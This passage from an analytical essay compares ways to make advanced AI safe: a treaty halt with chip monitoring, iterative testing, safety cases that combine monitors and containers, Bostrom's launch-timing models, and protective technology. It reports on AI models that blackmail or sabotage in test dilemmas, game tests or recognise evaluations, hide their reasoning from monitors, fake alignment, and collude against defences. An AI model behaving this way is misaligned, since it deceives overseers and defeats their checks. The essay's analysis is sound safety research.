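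Governments could check compliance because training advanced AI takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a handful of suppliers. Inspectors would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informers and intelligence agencies. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the banned level.

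That margin would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After five years, the sixteen chips could do in three days what once took them two years. A single discovery can also match around two years of such progress, as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) did, and an entirely new approach might need far fewer chips. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research, which Scher and colleagues say they dislike but consider necessary. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations.

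This is a serious answer to the objection about cheating, though it works much better for chips than for ideas. A warehouse full of chips is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity, but a researcher may need only a notebook to work on a new algorithm. Scher and colleagues accept that a secret state project might succeed, and that governments might then have to either let it win or abandon the treaty to compete with it. They also accept that the treaty could help authoritarian governments, though they think an unregulated race would concentrate power even more.

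Waiting makes all of this harder, so a halt also has a deadline. Chips spread, algorithms improve, and governments have more time to build secret facilities. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, inspectors would also have to control what people do with existing models.

Work on guarantees could help modestly here. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on chips to show what each chip is doing, so that inspectors can visit less often. Proving that such a device reports accurately is a far smaller task than proving that an AI is safe.

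MIRI insisted on proof in 2013, but its staff no longer require it to end the halt. They suggest ending the halt when, among other conditions, researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence.

### How quickly political will can change

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but believe it would if leaders understood the danger. Dalrymple conceded that a big enough warning could revive the idea of stopping, if it involved something other than human misuse. The attack on Hugging Face nearly fit that description. Wiener and two other state legislators called it a warning shot and asked the leading companies to agree on a common framework for slowing down.

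*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slower pace, and that other major developers backed it. Policymakers were still struggling to agree on what to do. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects that the industry should not regulate itself, least of all led by the company winning the race. The companies' support is still informative, because Dalrymple had thought some of them would rather race. It would be more convincing if any of them had given up something that a rival then gained.

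Politicians went further within days. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a proposal in the US Congress for a permanent ban and a new government department to police the industry. World leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint. Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed this but said the situation needed practical solutions.

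Then the U.S. and China, the two governments that matter most, made a deal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements of a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel might stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. This fits Dalrymple's prediction that they would cooperate only in ways that let both keep racing.

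The pressure continued into the winter. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported new demands for a halt after a senior figure at Meta warned that superintelligence was arriving. When Amodei proposed legislation to slow development, critics replied that it would still allow dangerous progress (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were by then promoting a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safeguards were in place. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

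These few months show that opinion can move much faster than Dalrymple's account suggests. They are weaker evidence that a halt is near, since bills are easy to introduce and neither the accord nor the dialogue restricts any training run. Scher and colleagues would start with measures to build trust and transparency, and the incident channel could count as one. But by their figure for progress in algorithms, each year spent on these first steps cuts the number of chips a cheater would need by two-thirds.

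## The case for testing and correcting real systems instead

Engineers have made most dangerous technology safer by building it, finding its faults and correcting them. Many AI researchers expect to make AI safe the same way. If they are right, nobody needs a guarantee, and people who work on proofs would do more good by looking for faults in real systems.

Goertzel proposed a programme of this kind in 2010, in an essay that IEET published. Researchers would study some early machines, and humanity would then choose its next step together, which might be to build a superhuman AI, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technology. Goertzel knew that believers in the Scary Idea would object that the early machines might themselves take off. Early machines now exist, though they are chatbots and coding assistants rather than artificial toddlers, and humanity has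 so far survived them. But companies are building more capable ones without waiting for the collective decision he proposed.

### Learning from many small failures

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in AI safety in December 2025. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over. New models are expensive and improve slowly during training, and each has so far been only somewhat better than the last.

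Garriga-Alonso's essay, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, concludes that today's tools "will probably suffice". One piece of evidence is an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. The model almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso infers that it was trying to please its managers, not pursuing a goal of its own. In another experiment, researchers penalised a model whenever a lie detector reacted to its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

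These results are encouraging, but a model that does whatever its managers seem to want is safe only with good managers, and lying 5% of the time is still a problem. Garriga-Alonso also relies on reading models' written reasoning, which has never revealed a plan to take over the world. That evidence is getting weaker. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

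Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is optimistic but more cautious. In early 2025, several companies' newest models were lying and cheating so often that he wrote a worried memo to colleagues. By the end of the year, newer models were behaving much better in audits where one AI tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he concludes that simple changes to training are very effective. He wants to build an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research, and whose work people can still understand, then have it solve the harder problem of aligning superintelligence.

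The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that plan. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expects companies to put powerful AI to work everywhere before any AI scientist has finished making it safe, and he doubts that one brilliant discovery will be enough. A commenter on Leike's essay argued that scientists correct one another because they make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

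Barak would use many layers of protection, including monitoring to catch whatever gets past the others. He points out that people already control companies and large computer programs without fully understanding them. He is sceptical of any safety method that shows no sign of working on current models, which would include most plans for proving advanced AI safe. Yet he wants AI to follow detailed specifications as reliably as anyone may require, and admits that nobody knows how to achieve this. His goal is therefore close to that of the people who want guarantees, though his methods are different.

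Barak's example of success is aviation, where about one commercial flight in 16 million ends in a fatal accident. But aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about a hundred, and he does not think AI developers have that long.

### Why Dalrymple became more optimistic

The most surprising optimist is Dalrymple, who spent years on proofs because he assumed that advanced AI could not be trusted. In January 2026, while still running Safeguarded AI, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. By mid-2026 he had lowered it to under 5%.

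One reason is a change in how developers train AI. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, and beat an earlier version that had studied a huge number of them. This alarmed Dalrymple because it suggested that AI could acquire dangerous skills without learning anything about human values. Today's language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Dalrymple argues in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a written conversation with an interviewer called Vals, that this gives them a good idea of what goodness is before anyone trains them to behave well.

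Dalrymple also cites experiments in which a model trained to write insecure computer code began to praise Hitler. This suggests that a model's good and bad traits are connected, so training one virtue may strengthen the others, though a vice could spread the same way. He thinks OpenAI's o3 came to lie habitually because its training rewarded passing tests too heavily, but he expects companies to correct such mistakes because customers won't buy products they can't trust.

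His own conversations with the models persuaded him most. He has questioned each new generation to see whether it was becoming wise. He thinks none was until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to improve. He believes they are discovering moral truths that exist independently of human opinion.

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that this evidence is so personal that he "can't even transfer" it, and that listeners would be wrong to change their minds because of his conviction. Gabriel Alfour, who debated him in *Dialogue* (2026), thinks that in long conversations a chatbot gradually changes how a person thinks and amplifies parts of their personality that have little connection to reality. He also said that models regularly try to deceive him. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive their users, but thought they had still grasped what goodness is,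 much as a student who understands calculus can make mistakes in an exam.

The public part of Dalrymple's case supports some optimism about models like today's, but not an estimate as low as 5%. He divides that figure into five dangers of about 1% each, and only one of them is that he is wrong about AI tending towards wisdom. About 1% is a very small allowance for error when nobody else can examine the theory's best evidence.

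The figure also leaves out much of what safe passage is meant to prevent. Dalrymple separately puts the chance of a somewhat dystopian concentration of power at 20–30%. He also thinks biological humans will inevitably lose all power gradually, though he thinks this need not be bad. But safe passage is defined as avoiding a permanent loss of human control, so by that definition he expects it to fail.

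### How far good behaviour spreads

Developers cannot train an AI on every situation it will meet, so what it learns in training has to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, mostly on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They gave it fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of the dilemmas.

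Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples less like the test, in which a person faced a dilemma and asked the AI for advice. These also reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why).

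In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

These are real successes for testing and correction, and none of them required a theorem. But they weaken one of Leike's examples. He reports that this kind of misbehaviour has been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Kutasov and colleagues, that model's blackmail rate was near zero because it had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Its test score therefore overstated how much its behaviour had improved in general.

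Another Anthropic experiment illustrates why a model's behaviour in training can be misleading. Researchers first trained one model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordable food, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. They then trained both models on the same examples of those preferences. Each model applied its own principle to new questions, but it would have been impossible to tell from their cheese choices alone which model had learned which principle.

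In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier results, in which some of Kutasov and colleagues' methods generalised and others did not. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, after work on much more capable models, so the advice examples did not solve the problem of poor generalisation.

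### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* trials go well, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately:

*p* = 3/*n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

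Three million trials may be feasible. If each takes an hour and a thousand copies of the system run at once, testers can finish in 125 days. Ruling out a disaster that must not happen even once is much harder. Suppose people will use a system a billion times, and its developers want at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe. The failure rate must then be below one in 100 billion, and showing this takes 300 billion trials, or 300 for every time people will use the system.

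The trials also have to resemble real use. The dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* were deliberately extreme, so a 1% failure rate in them does not mean that Claude would blackmail one employer in a hundred. A rate of zero would not rule out failures in situations the testers never imagined, either.

When developers release a more capable model, they have to restart the count of trials. The old model may have passed every trial because it couldn't find a way out of its container, and the new one may be able to. The old results are still useful if there is good reason to think the new model will behave similarly, but the count can't provide that reason.

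A worse problem arises if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it knows it is being tested, and it recognises all but one test in 10,000. Then only 300 of three million trials show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Even with no failures, the trials show only that its failure rate in real use is below 1%, not below one in a million.

This has already misled testers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of AI, Neel Nanda says Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Leike thinks the effect is real but small compared with the overall improvement. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. That is good evidence about one model,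 but Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. During training, Anthropic tells Claude that it is in an evaluation where breaking the rules is helpful, so that it won't come to see itself as bad when it cheats. Dalrymple suspects, though he can't prove it, that this is why Claude is ruthless when it runs a simulated business. A model that is ruthless in simulations could do serious damage if it mistook a real situation for one. Tests can also cause harm directly. In 2026, AI models broke into outside systems during tests.

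### When nobody can check the answers

Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models do. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, thinks this is why current models look so good. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) calls most of them "pretty well aligned" but argues that the hard problems have yet to appear. People can correct a fault only if they recognise it, and they may not be able to when an AI's actions are too complicated for them to follow.

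Hubinger worries most about training AI for long tasks such as running a company. Such training rewards an AI for gathering money and influence and for protecting itself. The AI might develop its own long-term goals and pretend to share its developers' goals so that they don't change it. Because it would appear to be doing well, further training would not correct it. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance of a catastrophe from this. In late 2025, he still considered it the greatest concern, because developers had done little training of this kind and so had learned little about the danger.

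He lowered his estimate of the danger of training on human text alone from 5–10% to 1–5% because models trained this way kept turning out to be harmless predictors. His willingness to lower an estimate in response to evidence makes his worry about longer tasks more credible.

But Hubinger proposes more testing rather than a switch to proofs. He wants researchers to build models with known faults on purpose, see which methods find and fix those faults, and look inside models for signs of deception. These tests could give developers practice before they face a fault they can't see, provided that the deliberate faults resemble the ones that arise by accident.

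Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods for supervising AI more capable than its overseers have worked better than he expected. But he expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He has written that a determined effort, with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%.

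Stuart Russell, who co-authored the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, would not accept a figure like that. He thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk society accepts from nuclear reactors or asteroids, and that they won't do so without regulation. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Dividing that by a million gives one in four million, and Greenblatt's 7% is 280,000 times higher.

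Russell's standard is reasonable for a risk that a few companies impose on everyone. But nobody can directly test whether it has been met, because there is only one civilisation to test on. Developers would have to test smaller things and use the results to argue that the whole is safe.

### Between testing and proof

A safety case is an argument of this kind. It can support a much lower estimate of risk than the same number of tests could support alone, because it breaks a disaster into steps. Suppose an AI can cause one only if it attempts sabotage, a monitor misses the attempt, and a secure container then fails to stop it. Developers might collect evidence for each step separately:

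| Step | Highest acceptable chance | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attempts sabotage** | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 ordinary tasks |
| **The monitor misses the attempt** | 1 in 100 | 300 staged attempts |
| **The container fails to stop it** | 1 in 100 | 300 staged escapes |

Multiplying the three figures gives a risk of at most one in ten million per task. Direct tests of the whole system would need 30 million trials to show this, whereas the separate tests need 3,600. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%, and careful developers would run more trials.)

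The saving depends on an argument that the steps fit together, and somebody has to defend that argument. If the AI attempts sabotage only when it knows the monitor will miss it, the second layer gives no protection, and the risk rises to one in 100,000. A safety case should explain why the AI can't know this, and independent critics should be able to look for flaws in the explanation.

Where proof is practical, it can replace testing. If engineers prove that the container's software never lets a program out, they need to test only the container's hardware and the people who look after it. A safety case is a practical kind of guarantee because the developers can also state when it expires. It might cover one model used for one purpose, and lapse as soon as that model shows a new ability to break into computers.

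Hubinger's objection still applies. People, or AI they trust, have to stage the attacks on the monitor and the container, and a much more capable AI might find a method they hadn't thought of. The 300 failed attempts would then be weak evidence. The developers would have to rely more on limits they can prove, or keep the AI away from anything it could use to cause a disaster.

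## The case for putting other technology first

Proofs, tests and treaties take time, and people die in the meantime. Some critics of caution would therefore speed up technology that helps people, including AI itself. Others would start with technology that protects people, such as air filters that stop epidemics and software that an AI can't break into.

### Deaths caused by delay

Goertzel's essay for IEET ends by answering the commenter who had compared his work to the Holocaust. He wrote that anyone who avoids building beneficial AI because of speculative worries is closer to "killing my grandma", since advanced AI could cure diseases and greatly lengthen life. He also suspected that unaided human minds couldn't cope with the other dangerous technologies already on the way, which would make advanced AI the best hope of surviving the century.

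About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Even if AI could eventually prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year might save more people than would die because of the delay. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. Goertzel's argument is a good reason to avoid delays that don't make the launch enough safer to justify the deaths in the meantime.

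### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the loss from delay on a much larger scale in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the stars could support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. Each century of delay in settling them would then mean the loss of about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Readers who doubt that simulated people are possible can assume ten billion ordinary people around each star instead, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

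Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and count people who may never exist, should put safety ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to favour going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for one billion, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of that future. One extra percentage point of risk that it never starts would lose just as much on average. He therefore thought that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, no realistic delay is too long if it makes safe passage even slightly more likely.

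The conclusion depends on giving the far future almost its full weight. Bostrom thought it would hold with some discounting, but if the discount rate is constant, it holds only when that rate is low. If a life counts for 1% less for each year it lies in the future, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year's delay.

Bostrom also saw that the answer changes for people with a person-affecting view, who care about those who exist or will exist anyway but see no loss in a happy person never being born. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy the distant future, extinction would take about 40 years from each person now alive, a disaster Bostrom put in the same range as poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live that long, they have a reason to hurry the technology, because they have to survive until it arrives. In 2003 he left open how to balance speed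 against safety in that case.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026) returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that considers only people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

The simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which happens with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if:

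(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is high because success would give people 35 times the years they already have. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom does not offer 97% as a risk the world should accept. He writes that the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, and he has said he wouldn't defend its person-affecting standpoint as the right one all things considered. The figure also assumes that the only choices are to launch now or never, and nobody faces that choice.

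### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile, one person in 40 dies each year of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling fast enough to make up for those deaths, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives:

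| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | None | 50% |
| **10%** | 9.4 years | 19% |
| **50%** | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| **90%** | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Very slow progress isn't worth waiting for, and very fast progress is soon finished. The longest waits come in between.

The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It grows to 11.3 if people value each future year of life 3% less than the one before, because the extra centuries then count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. Even an infinitely good life would shrink it only to 3.6, since people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, and when Bostrom accounts for this caution, the best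 wait becomes somewhat longer.

The model overstates the harm of short delays. A constant death rate of one in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it has 2.5% of people dying in the first year. By Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about 0.75%, because most people are not yet old. Putting 0.75% into the formula raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 20. That is too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay is probably still well above 9.4 years.

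### What faster safety research is worth

In the model, safety research is very valuable even to someone who cares only about people now alive. With a starting risk of 50%, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting for the best moment raises this to about 910. If faster research cuts the risk by 20% a year, life expectancy is about 1,060, the best wait is two years shorter, and the risk at launch is 10% instead of 19%. People who want AI soon and people who want it safe should therefore both want faster safety research.

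The same model can be used to estimate how long a guarantee is worth waiting for. Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a guarantee and 2% with one. People now alive would gain from waiting up to about eight years for it at Bostrom's death rate, and considerably longer at the real death rate. A total utilitarian would wait 180 million years. Dalrymple's original estimate of 5 to 10 years for his plan is therefore roughly within what even a fairly selfish person should accept, while Leahy's 30 to 60 years probably isn't. All of this assumes that the guarantee is certain to arrive and that everyone waits for it.

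### A short pause near the end

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because researchers can then study the actual system and use its help. In this version of the model, the risk falls very quickly for some weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and then more slowly. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach that stage soon, then pause for a few months to a few years before using the system widely.

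A pause also gives people time to run tests and act on the results. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a new system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk, an average of 42.5%. The average drops to 18% if the system passes one test and jumps to 76% if the system fails. Developers who respond to the result will do better than those who fix a launch date in advance. But this works only if the system can't recognise the tests.

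The plan also needs someone able to pause AI development. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to pause by using its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that leads now last only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but more could go wrong. If the military were exempt, the work might move there. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might leap ahead when the pause ended. A worldwide ban might never end, in which case everyone now alive would miss the benefits.

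A pause of a few months would be too short to develop a theory of guaranteed safety from scratch. For guarantees to play a part during the pause, researchers would have to build most of the tools beforehand, or the new system would have to build them very quickly.

### Future people and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!* that people care about more than their own lifespans. He cares about future generations, which Bostrom's model gives no weight. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

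One commenter on the paper changed the model so that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, this change extends the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend heavily on giving future people no weight at all.

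Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon operates only on patients who agree, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk. Häggström accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. The model gives a reason to take this seriously, because the best launch date varies from person to person. In the same example, someone who expects to live 10 more years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose by an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would therefore bring the date forward. That may be right, but it doesn't justify letting them impose the risk on everyone else.

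Häggström also accuses Bostrom of advancing a reckless conclusion while leaving himself room to say that he was only exploring one point of view. This is partly unfair, since Bostrom states the limits openly and had already written about future people in 2003. But he titles a table of these thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", which a hurried policymaker could easily take as advice.

Another commenter pointed out an odd consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom suggests reading the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. If a launch killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years each. Under the simplest model, this would be better than the average of 40 years without a launch. Hardly anyone would agree, so average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters, even to people who care only about those now alive.

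### Living longer without superintelligence

The surgery comparison also works only if there is no other treatment. Several commenters complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Others suggested preserving the brains of people who die, so that later technology might revive them. If that worked, delaying superintelligence would not have to deprive people who died in the meantime of longer lives.

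Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough would change the answer. If people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they now face in 9.5 years (five years at today's rate plus 45 at a tenth of it). He treats this as a variation on the main model and gives no probability for it. His doubts about timing are reasonable, because new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most of the world. Still, work on ageing would save lives whether AI came early or late, and it would make waiting for a guarantee much easier to accept.

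### Technology that protects

Anti-ageing medicine is one technology worth having before superintelligence. Differential technological development applies the idea more widely, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them. *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. In biology, for example, this approach would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

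Nielsen warns that it's often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles might be more willing to strike first. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or help governments control people. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, so anyone who funds protective technology should keep checking that it still protects.

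Nielsen also explains why protection needs funding. Markets are good at safety when a danger harms customers quickly and obviously. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, and other manufacturers soon learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets do badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across everyone. For example, a shop that installs air filters pays the whole cost, but most of the people it saves from an epidemic may never visit it.

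Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a programme of this kind in *d/acc* (2025). It would speed up the development of defences against disease, physical attack, hacking and manipulation. Buterin wants many people to control these defences, because a single powerful protector could itself become a danger.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) estimates that better air could cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, telling people at once when they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A disease whose carriers would otherwise each infect 15 people would then die out, because each would infect fewer than one on average. The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't mostly prevent the same infections.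 But even a factor of 9 would stop many diseases that now spread easily.

Buterin is also unusually optimistic about defending against hacking. A new AI that finds bugs helps attackers at first, but once software developers have it too, they can find the bugs before they release a program. He expects defenders of the most important systems to win eventually, but attackers might still do great damage before then.

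### Whether protection pays off in any case

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that if superintelligence is only about six years away, the world can't finish all these defences first. He therefore supports two ways to gain time. One is legal liability for harm that AI causes, which might extend to the owners of computers that an AI hijacks. The other is a switch that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so lasting safety would have to come from the defences.

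In a later essay, Buterin argues that making the world less vulnerable is worth trying "regardless of how the next 5-10 years of AI go". He is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. He objects that the scenario gives one AI astonishing new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters in people's buildings. Defences that would probably stop part of an attack might also deter an AI from attempting one.

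This requires a second AI that is on people's side. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that all the most capable AIs may be misaligned. They would then design the defences and could quietly leave out whatever would stop them. In the same discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested that developers could ask human experts to list the best defences and be suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what a missing item meant. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might work together against humanity and share what they gained.

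Some dangers may also have no defence. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Vaccines or sensors could make many of them harmless. The only protection against others might be to stop the research that leads to them. AI could speed up the discovery of such recipes. A guarantee that AI does what its users want would not remove this danger, because an AI that obeyed a doomsday cult would be as dangerous as one that obeyed nobody.

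Buterin's claim therefore holds for some dangers but not all. Defences that people build before they have to rely on AI they can't trust would help against natural epidemics, criminals and weaker rogue AIs, whether or not anyone completes a guarantee. Post-quantum cryptography is a good example.

Protection can also allow more time to develop guarantees. If a system could cause a catastrophe only by hacking power grids, it is no longer dangerous once engineers secure the grids. Some of the work also overlaps. Buterin counts formal verification among his defences, and Safeguarded AI has turned to making society harder to damage.

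When protective technology and work on a guarantee compete for money, the choice depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose there is a 10% risk from human misuse and weaker AIs, and another 10% from a superintelligence that no defence can stop. If protective technology halves the first risk, it removes five percentage points. If a guarantee would eliminate the second but has a 10% chance of arriving in time, working on it removes one point on average. But if the first risk is 1% and the second is 19%, protective technology removes half a point and work on a guarantee removes 1.9.

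## How fast proof is getting cheaper, and what it still does not reach

For decades, proving that a program worked took far longer than writing it, so engineers wrote proofs only for small programs whose failure would do serious damage. AI has recently made proofs much easier to produce. This improves the odds of finishing a guarantee before the deadline, and the improvement is larger if proof makes up more of the work.

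### The cost before AI

The best-known example is the operating-system core seL4. In 2009, a team in Australia finished the first proof that its code was correct. The core had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools that other projects could reuse. The other 11 work out to three or four lines of code verified per person per working day. At that rate, a million-line program would have taken more than 1,200 person-years.

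The work also continued after 2009, because each new type of processor needs more proof. Proofcraft, a company that extends the seL4 proofs, has been working on the kind of processor found in most phones. It proved that the code was correct on that processor in 2024 and proved one security property in 2025. In August 2026, it finished proving that the core also stops programs from learning one another's secrets (Proofcraft, 2026).

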